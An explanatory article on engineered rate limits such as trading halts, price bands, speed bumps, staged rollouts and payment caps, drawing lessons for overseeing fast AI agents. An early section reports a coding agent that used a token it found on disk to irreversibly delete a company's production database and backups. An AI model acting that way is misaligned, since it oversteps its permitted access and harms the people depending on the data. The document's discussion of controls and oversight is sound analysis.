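# Circuit Breakers, Speed Bumps and Staged Rollouts as Engineered Rate Limits

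## What an engineered rate limit is and what human pace used to limit

An engineered rate limit is a rule, built into an automated system, that restricts how fast the system can act or how much it can do. For example, stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too far in one day, and software companies give a new version to a small share of users before the rest get it. Payment networks refuse transfers above a certain size, and firms that sell access to AI models restrict how many requests a customer may send each minute. The rule takes effect without anyone having to decide about each trade, release, payment or request. Industries have different names for these rules, but "throttle" here means any of them.

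When people carried out each step of a task, their speed limited, less deliberately, how much could go wrong before somebody noticed. A clerk copying the wrong price onto order slips could spoil a few dozen in a morning, and the colleagues who handled each slip afterwards could notice the error. AI agents, which are AI models that take a series of actions through software tools to complete a task, remove that limit. A built-in throttle might restore it.

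### Human pace as an accidental safeguard

Financial markets ran into this problem well before AI agents did. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, wrote in its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) that safeguards which "relied on human judgment and speeds" needed re-evaluation now that machines did the trading. The CFTC had recent accidents in mind. On 6 May 2010, major share indices lost more than 5% of their value within minutes after an automated order set off a steep fall. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital sent a mass of errant orders that moved the prices of nearly 150 securities and cost the firm about $440 million. The CFTC asked for comment on a long list of possible controls, many of them throttles such as limits on messages and executions, maximum order sizes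 and trading pauses.

A person entering orders by hand was slow, but also looked at the orders and could judge them. A throttle restores only the slowness, and it is not obvious that slowness alone provided the protection.

An incident in April 2026 shows what can happen when an AI agent removes the limit of human pace. A coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 misread a routine task and deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, along with the backups. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. According to Mahmoud Abdelwahab, writing for the hosting company Railway, the agent found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to call Railway's programming interface, which carried out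 deletions immediately and with no way to undo them. Customers who made the same deletion by hand through Railway's web dashboard already had 48 hours to reverse it. Railway later recovered the data.

That arrangement was not careless by the standards of a few years earlier. Deployment scripts had long relied on the interface carrying out their requests immediately, and a person had written each script. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) finds the same assumption across the field, where most current controls presuppose AI systems that are short-lived, narrow in scope or supervised by a person. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) adds that oversight becomes harder still when several agents, and the subagents they start, interact at "superhuman speed and scale".

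### Five forms of throttle

The five basic forms of throttle are halts, price bands, delays, stages and caps. They differ in what they measure, what triggers them, what they do once triggered and how they end.

A halt stops an activity altogether for a time. US stock exchanges all halt trading together when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls far enough below the previous day's close. A fall of 7% stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. From 3:25 p.m. onwards, only the 20% threshold applies. Nobody has to judge whether a fall is serious enough to stop trading, or when to end a 15-minute halt.

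A circuit breaker is a throttle that stops activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset threshold. The term has two other meanings that are not the main subject here. It can refer to a software pattern in which a program stops calling a service that keeps failing, or to a 2024 method of training AI models to interrupt their own harmful outputs.

A price band leaves trading open but confines it to a moving range. US exchanges apply one to single stocks under the LULD Plan, short for "limit up/limit down". Computers take the average price of a stock's trades over the previous five minutes, the reference price, and set a floor and a ceiling around it:

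price band = reference price ± (reference price × percentage)

For a large company's share with a reference price of $25 and a percentage of 5%, trades can take place only between $23.75 and $26.25. The band applies throughout the ordinary trading day without having to be triggered. It moves with the average price, but only when the new reference price differs from the old one by at least 1%. If the lowest price that sellers are asking drops to the $23.75 floor and those offers are still standing 15 seconds later, the exchange that lists the stock declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

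A delay makes every message wait for a fixed time before it takes effect. In markets it is usually called a speed bump. The American stock exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 44 miles of coiled optical fibre. The coil, together with the distance and connections on either side of it, delays each order by 350 microseconds. This delay does not depend on any measurement or trigger. According to IEX's *The Speed Bump*, it gives the exchange time to receive price data from other markets, which is not delayed, and update its own prices before it executes a trade. Otherwise a fast trader could buy or sell at an out-of-date price.

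The IEX coil's delay is 350 microseconds, which Bollerman, in *A NYSE Speed Bump You Weren't Aware Of*, compares with one-thousandth of the blink of an eye. No person can review anything in that time. The coil works by letting one machine catch up with another, so its success or failure is only indirect evidence about throttles meant to let people catch up.

A staged rollout releases a change to growing shares of users or machines, with a check between stages. The small first stage is called a canary deployment, after the caged birds that miners once carried to detect gas. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a new version of a web service with a defect that makes 20% of requests fail. If engineers first release it to only 5% of traffic, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. An automated check compares the canary's error rate with that of the control, the part of the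 service still running the old version. If the gap is too wide, the system will pause the rollout and return to the old version "or perhaps contact a human". If the rates are similar, the rollout proceeds. A staged rollout therefore expands a change only after the numbers look good, whereas a trading halt interrupts activity that is otherwise allowed to continue.

A transaction cap limits the size of one transaction or the total over a period. FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant-payment service, raised its limit on customer payments from $1 million to $10 million on 12 November 2025, according to Federal Reserve Financial Services' *Customer credit transfer and liquidity management transfer network limit increases* (2025). Banks may set lower limits for themselves. A payment above the limit does not go through, however long the sender waits, but other payments are unaffected. Federal Reserve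 Financial Services also lets banks set a threshold on cumulative activity, which they might set high for business customers and low for new account holders. A limit that applies separately to each account, user, agent or firm is a per-entity cap.

A cap on the total over a period lifts as time passes. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a program that sits between a group of AI agents and the company supplying their model, and counts the requests sent within a sliding window. When the count reaches the limit, new requests wait until the oldest one drops out of the window. The program is meant to keep the agents within the supplier's quota, not to prevent harm, but a safety cap on an agent's actions could use the same counter.

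### Detection, response and reversal

How long a harmful process runs depends on two intervals. Detection latency is the time from the start of the harmful activity until a person or system detects it. Response latency is the time from detection until the activity stops. Either can be long when the other is short. For example, a monitor may flag a fault within a second, but the fault may continue all night because the engineer who would fix it is asleep.

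European trading law sets a time limit for raising an alert but not for responding to it. *General organisational requirements* (European Commission, 2016) obliges firms that trade by algorithm to have monitoring systems that raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event, but it requires only a process to take remedial action "as soon as possible". That is probably realistic, since a person has to read the alert, believe it and work out what to do. But it leaves a gap when the activity is fast. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an alert at the five-second limit would have left somebody four seconds to understand it and intervene.

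A circuit breaker cuts response latency to almost nothing, because the same system that detects that a threshold has been crossed also stops the activity. A delay or a cap doesn't change detection or response latency, but it reduces what the system can do in the meantime, which helps more with some kinds of harm than with others.

Stopping an activity does not undo what it has already done, so it also matters whether someone can reverse the effects, and how soon. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write, defend and attack software, counts an action as reversible only if an organisation can undo it "on a timescale the organisation can tolerate". The PocketOS case arguably fails that test even though the data was restored, because a rental business without its records for 30 hours has already suffered much of the damage.

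A delay can make an irreversible action reversible. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway changed its programming interface to match its dashboard, as *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May. A deletion request now takes the data out of use but leaves it recoverable for 48 hours. That delay is about half a billion times as long as the one at IEX, and long enough for people to act. It still protects only against mistakes that someone notices and corrects in that time. Someone is likely to notice the loss of a live database, but not the loss of an archive that nobody opens until the end of the year.

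Some actions have no such window. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that returning a system to an earlier condition requires a well-defined safe state, and there may be none once an agent has taken consequential steps in the outside world. For example, an agent's operator can restore a deleted file from a copy but cannot recall an email that a stranger has already read.

### Approval steps and off switches

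Human approval steps and manual off switches resemble throttles and often work alongside them. An approval step makes an action wait until a person agrees to it, and an off switch lets a person stop a system that is already running. Unlike a throttle, both need a person at the moment of use.

Guidance for trading firms illustrates the boundary between throttles and approval steps. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) separates "hard blocks" from "soft blocks". A hard block is a throttle that stops any order beyond a set price, value or volume. The trader cannot override it, and should not be able to get round it by slicing the order into smaller pieces. A soft block is closer to an approval step in which traders approve their own orders. It has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can still go ahead, preferably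 after a deliberate action such as retyping the order.

People still decide where a hard block sits, but they decide in advance. ESMA expects trading, risk and compliance staff to set the parameters together, and allows changes only after a thorough review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends the same shift for AI systems. An accountable person defines an "action envelope" beforehand, specifying which actions a machine may take at full speed and within what bounds. Any other action waits for approval or is unavailable to the machine. The paper argues that some security decisions, such as cutting off a computer that is leaking data, cannot wait for a person, and that a rule requiring approval for each of them would only appear to provide control and would soon be removed by organisations.

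Approval steps are also rate-limited by how much a reviewer can read carefully. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that organisations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and watch for signs of strain, partly by tracking how many planted errors reviewers catch. Above that load, under the proposal, the system must add latency, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The first two measures are throttles, and human approval of a fast system comes to depend on such throttles upstream because reviewers would otherwise keep up by reading less.

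The problem with an off switch is the delay before someone uses it. European trading rules require "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all of a firm's unexecuted orders immediately, but someone has to decide to use it, and trades that have already gone through stand. The EU's AI Act likewise requires a "stop" button or something similar on high-risk AI systems, though lawmakers have postponed these obligations to December 2027 and August 2028. Gardhouse and colleagues call it naive to assume, as the Act does, that an overseer can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that halting the agent is technically feasible.

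An automatic switch doesn't have to wait for a person, but somebody has to specify in advance which event should trigger the shutdown. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that this will often be possible for agents working in unfamiliar situations. A person can react to trouble nobody foresaw, but only after noticing it. The European Commission's rules combine the two approaches. A trading system must shut itself off after a strategy has executed a preset number of times, and it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The 15-minute halts on US stock exchanges both start and end automatically.

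## Market-wide trading halts

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts because of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 508 points, or 22.6%. Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that the Brady Commission, which investigated the crash for the Reagan administration, put part of the blame on portfolio insurance. Investors using this strategy protected their shareholdings by selling stock-index futures, contracts whose value follows a stock index. They had to sell more futures as prices fell, so selling led to more selling. Later studies have questioned how much this contributed to the crash. The commission also recognised that traders who could not sell in one market would move to another, so any halt had to stop trading in stocks and futures together.

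Stock exchanges had no limits on price moves, while futures exchanges had daily limits meant to restrict how much cash losing traders had to pay in each day. The exchanges eventually agreed on a joint timed halt, which the industry adopted in 1988. According to Kodres, the designers did not expect a pause to change the direction of prices, but hoped it would stop a panic from pushing them too far.

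*Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares this kind of panic to a bank run. A depositor who thinks a bank is sound may still withdraw money because others are withdrawing theirs, and a shareholder may likewise sell because others are selling. In 1987 it was unclear whether halts would help. France, Switzerland and Israel already had strict circuit breakers, and *Critical Market Crashes* lists them among the countries with the largest losses. That is weak evidence against halts, since countries with volatile markets may be the most likely to adopt them.

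The US market-wide halt was first triggered on 27 October 1997, when the Dow fell 554 points. This was a larger point drop than in the 1987 crash, but it came to only 7.2% because the index had risen so much in the ten years since. Connault (2020), in *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)*, quotes the prevailing verdict that the halt was "needless at best". Regulators then raised the first threshold to 10%. In the crash of 6 May 2010 the Dow fell 9.2% and trading continued, but this time most people thought a halt would have been better. Regulators lowered the threshold to 7%, measured on the S&P 500, and the present rule took effect in April 2013. In an interview for Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, MIT finance professor Hui Chen says that regulators designed these rules largely by "intuition and trial and error".

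### How a halt begins and how trading reopens

If the S&P 500 closed at 5,000 the day before, the 7%, 13% and 20% thresholds are 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. Each can trigger a halt only once a day, so after the first 15-minute halt the index can fall below 4,650 again without stopping trading.

The index's publisher calculates its value every second. Central data processors, which distribute market prices, send the exchanges a message when the index breaches a threshold. Each exchange then stops trading in the stocks it lists, and the other exchanges stop trading those stocks when the processors relay its messages. On 9 March 2020, during the first halt of the pandemic, one exchange matched a trade in eBay shares more than 60 milliseconds after Nasdaq, which lists eBay, had stopped trading them. Connault considers this largely harmless.

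A much longer delay that morning came from the index. The official S&P 500 uses a stock's previous closing price until the stock first trades that day. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opens stocks partly by hand, which can take minutes. By 9:30:03 a.m., only 200 of the 369 NYSE-listed stocks in the index had traded, and the index showed a fall of 5.6%. A fund that tracks the same stocks had already fallen more than 7% at about 9:10, in trading before the official open. The index reached the threshold at 9:34:13, and the exchanges responded in a fraction of a second. Connault estimates that an index based on current prices would have reached the threshold at 9:30:01, which puts the detection latency at more than four minutes.

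During a halt, traders can still enter, change and cancel orders, but exchanges do not match them, so orders that would normally trade at once pile up. Just before trading resumed on 9 March, the highest bid on Nasdaq for QQQ, a fund that tracks large Nasdaq companies, was $205, while the lowest offer was $187. About 25,000 shares on each side overlapped around $193. A stock's listing exchange reopens trading by combining the waiting orders in an auction and filling as many as it can at a single price.

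### What traders do during the pause

A halt can improve prices only through what people and programs do while it lasts. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the traditional argument that brokers need time to contact clients for new instructions or more margin, the cash traders put up to cover possible losses. Kodres adds that buyers may come forward, and that the clearing house, which guarantees futures trades, can check whether its members are able to pay. Computer systems can also work through their backlog. Much of this is useful even if nobody changes their mind about what shares are worth. Kodres thinks it matters a good deal because traders who have trouble executing orders begin to mistrust the market as well as fear falling prices.

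Connault looked for signs of this activity in the order records for 9 March. Traders added orders throughout the halt, with a burst at 9:44:13, when Nasdaq first published the imbalance between buy and sell orders. At times many orders disappeared at once while nothing else was happening in the market, which may have been people intervening by hand. Computers can run an auction in less than 15 minutes, so the length of the halt makes sense only if people use the time. Connault leaves it to traders to say whether they do.

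Traders also do not all see the same information during a halt. During the 15-minute halt on 9 March, the public data feed carried almost no updates, and only the exchanges' own feeds showed orders arriving. Traders without those feeds had very little new information to consider while they waited.

Halts may also affect how traders behave when the market is open. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, describe an argument that informed traders will watch prices less closely if they know a halt will alert them to trouble. Fewer of them would then be ready to trade when a fall begins.

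### Whether the halts of March 2020 helped

The 7% threshold triggered trading halts four times between 9 and 18 March 2020, but the market never reached the 13% threshold. According to an NYSE article quoted by Kodres, to which Nicholas Brady of the Brady Commission contributed, the market stayed near the 7% mark for most of the remaining session on three of the four days. On 16 March it stayed there until noon, and then the loss became almost twice as large.

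The World Federation of Exchanges used high-frequency records of trades and quotes to examine market conditions around the four halts. On average, after trading resumed, share returns stabilised, selling pressure eased, trading became cheaper and prices became more informative. Selling pressure fell more than it did after halts in single stocks. The federation represents the exchanges that operate these halts, so it has an interest in finding that they work. A bigger problem is that market conditions are unusually bad just before a halt, so some improvement was likely even without one.

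*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* approaches the same four halts with a method called difference-in-differences. It compares the change across a halt with the change in a comparison group that had no halt:

effect of the halt = (after − before, with a halt) − (after − before, without a halt)

The subtraction removes whatever would have happened anyway, as long as both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. That condition is hard to meet here because a market-wide halt leaves no US stock trading normally to compare against.

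The researchers used tick data, a detailed record of trades and quotes, and found that halts increased volatility immediately after the market reopened. The spread between the prices quoted to buyers and sellers also widened. But trading volume rose, and traders bought more of the stocks that had been hit hardest. They concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market despite making conditions worse at first.

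The WFE found steadier returns and lower trading costs after trading reopened, while the difference-in-differences study found larger price swings and wider spreads, which make trading more expensive. The results may differ partly because of timing, since averaging over a longer period can hide a few volatile minutes. The baseline may also matter, because volatility after a halt could be lower than in the panic before it but still higher than it would have been without the halt.

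Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts of March 2020. He saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" in the data as the index approached the threshold, and the spread of the pandemic was a good reason for share prices to fall. But four halts within ten days, all at the same threshold and during the same crisis, are not enough evidence to settle whether the market needed them.

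### China's four trading days

China's circuit breaker lasted less than a week. Regulators introduced it on 1 January 2016 to steady the market after the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, fell 45% between June and August 2015. A 5% move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, but at 1:33 p.m. the index's loss reached 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the 5% threshold tripped at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the open, and the 7% threshold at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. Investors could trade for roughly 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the breaker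 from 8 January, after the stock market had lost more than 10% of its value in four trading days.

The narrow gap between the thresholds made the first halt dangerous. When Chinese trading resumed with the index 5% down, a further fall of about 2.1% was enough to reach the second threshold, at 7%. In the US, an index that has fallen 7% must fall about another 6.5% to reach the second threshold, at 13%. The second Chinese halt also kept investors from selling until the next day, while the second US halt lasts 15 minutes. Anyone in China who needed cash therefore had a strong reason to sell as soon as the market reopened after the first halt, and other investors knew this.

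Jian and colleagues argue that the breaker itself may have contributed to the falls, since they find no major economic shock or announcement during those four days. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, also conclude that it failed to stabilise the market. The halts made prices slower to absorb information and contributed to volatility and speculation. Chen's explanation is that the 5% threshold was too tight for a market where prices already moved a lot for ordinary reasons.

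### The magnet effect

The magnet effect is the tendency of an approaching halt to speed up the selling that triggers it. Subrahmanyam's 1994 model shows how this could happen among traders who have no special information but need to trade for other reasons, such as raising cash. Without a halt, they spread their sales over time. If a halt looks likely, they sell sooner, before it can stop them, and their combined sales push the price towards the threshold.

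*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the same market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, a halt forces investors to keep their shares even if news arrives that would make them want to sell. That risk makes shares less attractive as the price nears the threshold for a halt. Some investors try to sell before then, and the price has to fall further before anyone will buy. Prices become more volatile, large falls become more common than large rises, and trading increases.

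The added volatility makes the halt itself more likely. Suppose a price moves at random, with no tendency to rise or fall. The probability that it touches a threshold before a given time is then

P = 2Φ(−d / s)

where d is the distance to the threshold, s is the standard deviation of the price's movement over the time left, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve lying below a value. With a threshold 1% away and a standard deviation of 1%, the probability is about 32%. If fear of the halt doubles the standard deviation to 2%, it rises to about 62%.

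The same formula shows why the effect is hard to test. If the price moves to 0.5% from the threshold, the probability of hitting it also rises to 62%, with no change in anyone's behaviour. To demonstrate a magnet effect, researchers therefore have to show that trading near a threshold differs from what it would have been without the halt rule.

Chen and colleagues tested their model on transactions in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold. This let them use ordinary days as well as the very few on which a halt occurred. As the model predicts, volatility and trading volume rose and large falls became more likely as the market neared the threshold, and the rise in volatility accelerated close to it. But the same rule was in force throughout, and steep falls tend to be volatile whether or not a halt is near.

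Jian and colleagues had a better comparison because China's breaker was in place only briefly. They analysed second-by-second futures data and used a control period without a breaker, when the index also moved far enough that a breaker would have halted trading. With the breaker in place, sudden price jumps became more likely as the index approached the threshold. In the control period, the distance to the same level made no significant difference. Near the threshold, traders' demand for immediate trades rose but the supply of standing orders did not, which helps to explain the jumps.

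But they found no increase in ordinary volatility or in the probability that the next price move would be downwards. This differs from the US result, perhaps partly because they removed jumps before measuring volatility. If the magnet effect appears as sudden jumps, researchers who look only at average price movements could miss it.

The WFE also found evidence against the magnet effect: just before the March 2020 halts, traders held back from aggressive trading instead of rushing to sell. Kodres looked at the same days and thought that prices accelerated towards the threshold and that the magnet effect occurred. Sifat and Mohamad found inconsistent results across the wider literature. They note that market-wide halts are extremely rare, that rules vary between exchanges, and that much of the early work used daily prices, which cannot show what happens in the last minutes before a halt.

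The Chinese result is the most convincing of these because it includes a period without the breaker. But it comes from only four trading days, under a rule that gave investors unusually strong reasons to hurry. It is good evidence that a badly designed halt can speed up a fall, but much weaker evidence about the US rule, where the thresholds are further apart and the first two halts are short.

### South Korea's ten halts in 2026

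South Korea's circuit breaker tripped more often in 2026 than in all previous years combined. According to Financial News (2026), the breaker on the KOSPI, the country's main share index, tripped 13 times between its introduction in 2000 and mid-July 2026, seven of them in 2026. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) counted the halt of 6 November as the tenth of the year.

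South Korea's rule resembles the American one. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) gives thresholds of 8%, 15% and 20% for declines in the index. At 8% and 15%, trading stops for 20 minutes and then reopens through a 10-minute auction at a single price. At 20%, the market closes for the day. The first halt begins only after the index has stayed beyond the 8% threshold for a minute, so that a momentary dip doesn't stop the market.

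On 28 July the exchange halted trading after the KOSPI fell just over 8%. The index still closed 10.84% down, and the exchange halted trading again the next day, according to IANS's *Seoul shares in free fall, bourse operator issues circuit breaker for Kospi* (2026). Prices fell much further over the following months. The index stood at about 8,200 when the fifth halt of the year began in June, according to Herald Business's *5 of 11 all-time circuit breakers triggered in 2026 alone* (2026), and at about 4,900 when the tenth began in November. The halts' designers never expected them to reverse a decline, so these losses don't show that the halts failed. None of the ten falls reached the 15% threshold on the day of its halt, but nobody knows how many would have without the halt.

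Korea also has a milder limit, the sidecar, which suspends computer-driven program trading for five minutes when stock-index futures move 5% and stay there for a minute. Im (2026), in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, counted 49 sidecars on the KOSPI by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the global financial crisis. Market experts told Im that the rule, unchanged since 2001, was out of date. It cannot distinguish a market in real trouble from a brief imbalance caused by one large trade.

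The market-wide halt and the sidecar can also overlap. On 6 November the market halted about three minutes after opening. Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026) reported that a sidecar followed at 9:34 a.m., shortly after trading resumed. The sidecar may not have reflected new selling, because its 5% threshold is measured from the previous day's close and a market reopening 8% down is probably already past it.

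Funds that amplify a stock's daily returns are one suspected cause of the repeated halts. Five of the first seven halts came after the end of May, when such funds tied to the chipmakers Samsung Electronics and SK hynix began trading. A fund that promises twice a stock's daily return holds $200 of exposure to the stock for every $100 of investors' money. If the stock falls 10%, the exposure drops to $180 and the investors' money to $80, so the fund must sell $20 of exposure to restore the two-to-one ratio. Like portfolio insurance in 1987, it sells because prices have fallen. Fortune (2026) reported that small investors had also put about 78 trillion won ($54.2 billion) into KOSPI shares in May and June. The timing does not prove that either group caused the halts, because fears about AI spending and interest rates were also driving technology shares down.

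A fund of this kind must still sell after a pause, although the pause may give buyers time to arrive. The 8% threshold also stayed the same while Korean shares became far more volatile, so falls that had once been exceptional repeatedly stopped the market. Chen recommends setting thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading, rather than relying on price alone. Regulators would then have to define disorderly trading in advance, which is harder than choosing a percentage.

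## Price bands on single stocks

Market-wide halts depend on an index, so the prices of individual stocks can collapse without triggering a halt, as happened in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. The US price bands known as limit up/limit down were among the reforms that followed.

### The flash crash

Markets were already nervous about economic news from Europe on May 6, 2010, and by mid-afternoon sellers were struggling to find buyers. One firm then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion, according to *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner's statement on the official investigation. The program sent orders at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

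That 9% was a kind of throttle, but it limited the firm's share of trading rather than its speed, so the program sold fastest when trading was heaviest. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would offer 4,500 in the next. If alarmed traders pushed the volume to 200,000, it would offer 18,000.

Arbitrageurs, who trade on price differences between linked markets, spread the disruption beyond futures within minutes. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, report that between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Prices then recovered, and after the close the exchanges agreed to cancel all those trades.

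Cancelling trades afterwards can hurt buyers who have already resold their shares. If someone buys a $40 share for $10 and quickly resells it for $30, and only the purchase is cancelled, they still have to deliver the share. Traders who fear this may stay away from a falling market, when buyers are most needed.

The first remedy was a circuit breaker for each stock, which the exchanges introduced in stages from June 2010. If a price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in that stock stopped for at least five minutes. But the breaker responded to completed trades, so it could not prevent the bad trade that triggered it, and one mistaken trade could halt a stock that had nothing wrong with it. Limit up/limit down works from quotes, the prices at which traders are offering to buy and sell, and is meant to block trades outside the band. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates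 US stock markets, approved it as a pilot in May 2012, and the exchanges phased it in between April 2013 and May 2014.

### How the bands work on a $40 share

A band's width depends on the type of stock and its price. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) gives the current percentages. Tier 1, which covers the companies in two indices of large US firms and the more heavily traded funds, has a band of 5% on either side of the reference price. Tier 2, which covers nearly all other stocks, has a band of 10%. For shares between $0.75 and $3, the band is 20% in both tiers, and for shares below $0.75 it is 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the percentages double for Tier 1 and for the cheaper Tier 2 shares.

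Suppose a Tier 1 share has averaged $40 over the past five minutes. Its band runs from $38 to $42. If that average falls 1% to $39.60, the reference price moves to $39.60 and the floor to $37.62, as long as the old reference price has stood for at least 30 seconds. A slow decline can therefore go on all day without reaching the floor.

Suppose a large sell order uses up every bid above $38. The lowest offer drops to $38, the highest remaining bid is $37.80, and the share enters a limit state. The data processors that publish the bands flag the $37.80 bid as non-executable, so nobody can sell to that buyer, and the share can trade only at $38. The reference price freezes. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $38 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, normal trading resumes. Otherwise the listing exchange declares a five-minute pause that applies everywhere the share trades.

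The share reopens through an auction like the one at the start of the day. The old band does not restrict the auction price, so the rule limits the speed of a fall but not its total size. If the auction produces a price of $36, that becomes the new reference price, with a band from $34.20 to $37.80.

The 15-second wait is meant to separate a brief shortage of orders from a real change in the share's value. A stock can also enter a straddle state, in which the highest bid has dropped below the floor but the lowest offer, such as $39, is still inside the band. Anyone who wants to sell immediately then has no eligible buyer. A straddle state can last indefinitely unless the listing exchange chooses to declare a pause.

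### The morning of 24 August 2015

The bands had their first severe test on Monday, 24 August 2015. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reproduces the opening pages of an SEC research note, reports that SPY, the most actively traded S&P 500 fund, was already more than 5% below Friday's close before the market opened. The main stock-index futures contract had reached its own 5% limit, and trading in it stopped from 9:25 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, so traders lost one of their best guides to prices.

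SPY opened 5.2% down, was 7.8% down by 9:35, and had climbed back above its opening price by 9:40. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of S&P 500 companies fell at least 10% below Friday's close. Trading volume was several times normal, but far fewer standing orders were available to absorb it. For exchange-traded funds and similar products, the quantity on offer close to the current price was more than 90% below normal.

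By 9:35, the NYSE had opened only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. The official index still used Friday's prices for the rest and never showed a fall of more than 5.2%. At live prices, the index would have been down 8%, beyond the 7% threshold for a market-wide halt. The use of old prices therefore prevented a halt in 2015, and the same fault delayed the halt of 9 March 2020 by four minutes.

The single-stock rule, by contrast, triggered 1,278 halts that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of such products had none. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (2016), which counted exchange-traded funds alone, found that 302 of 1,569 moved far enough to trigger a pause.

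Nadig (2015) points out in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump* that about 60% of the 1,278 halts came while prices were recovering from their lows. This can happen when a fund reopens too low. Suppose a fund whose holdings are worth $40 a share reopens at $30 because few buyers took part in the auction. Under the 10% band that then applied to Tier 1 before 9:45, its new ceiling is $33. Buyers who recognise the bargain push the price up to $33 within seconds, nobody is willing to sell at that price, and 15 seconds later trading stops again with the fund still priced below the value of its holdings. Nadig expected the SEC to reconsider treating rises and falls alike, since most investors worry only about falls, but the bands are still symmetrical.

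Short pauses may have contributed to the repeated halts. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes a complaint that five minutes was too little "for the underlying markets to find a point of stability", and that some thinly traded stocks and funds therefore stopped again almost immediately. Christie, Corwin and Harris (2002), as summarised by Moise and Flaherty, studied Nasdaq halts in 1997 and 1998 and found that trading was more volatile and more expensive after five-minute halts than after halts that lasted until the following morning. But trading resumes with a full regular opening after an overnight halt, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

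### Pricing a fund whose stocks have stopped

An exchange-traded fund's price normally stays close to the value of its holdings because professional traders watch both. If the fund becomes cheaper than its holdings, they buy the fund and sell the stocks. To do this, they need current prices for the stocks and the ability to trade them.

A halt in the stocks takes away both. Suppose 40% of a fund, by value, is in stocks that are not trading, and each of them could be anywhere between unchanged and 15% down. The value of the whole fund is then uncertain by

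0.40 × 15% = 6%

A trader who would usually bid a cent or two below the fund's value now has to bid up to 6% below it to be safe, or not bid at all. Today's 5% band is narrower than that, so the uncertainty alone could halt the fund. Traders who use the fund's price as a guide to other funds, options or futures then lose that guide, so a halt meant to contain trouble in a few stocks can spread it to otherwise unaffected securities.

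InvestmentNews reports that fund prices plunged on 24 August while nearly half of the underlying stocks had not started trading on the NYSE. Most of those stocks were late to open and had not hit a price band, but the effect on anyone pricing a fund is the same. Traders could still get prices from other exchanges where the late stocks were trading, but those prices were thinner and less reliable.

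The largest fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 index holds no NYSE-listed stocks, and all its holdings opened on time, yet Nadig notes that it fell about as far below the value of its holdings as a leading S&P 500 fund did. Missing prices cannot explain that discount. But more than 40% of Nasdaq-100 companies fell at least 10% below their previous close in the first 15 minutes, and prices that move that fast may be nearly as hard to work from as missing prices.

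Gerig and Murphy examined why some funds paused, using a sample of 926. They compared each fund's first hour of trading with the same hour on four earlier Mondays, and measured the fall in standing orders during the first minute. Funds in the top quarter for increases in volume were seven times as likely to pause as those in the bottom quarter. The ratio was five for loss of standing orders and 21 for correlation with the S&P 500. A fund's size, usual trading volume and usual supply of orders did not predict whether it paused, so choosing a large, heavily traded fund would not have protected investors.

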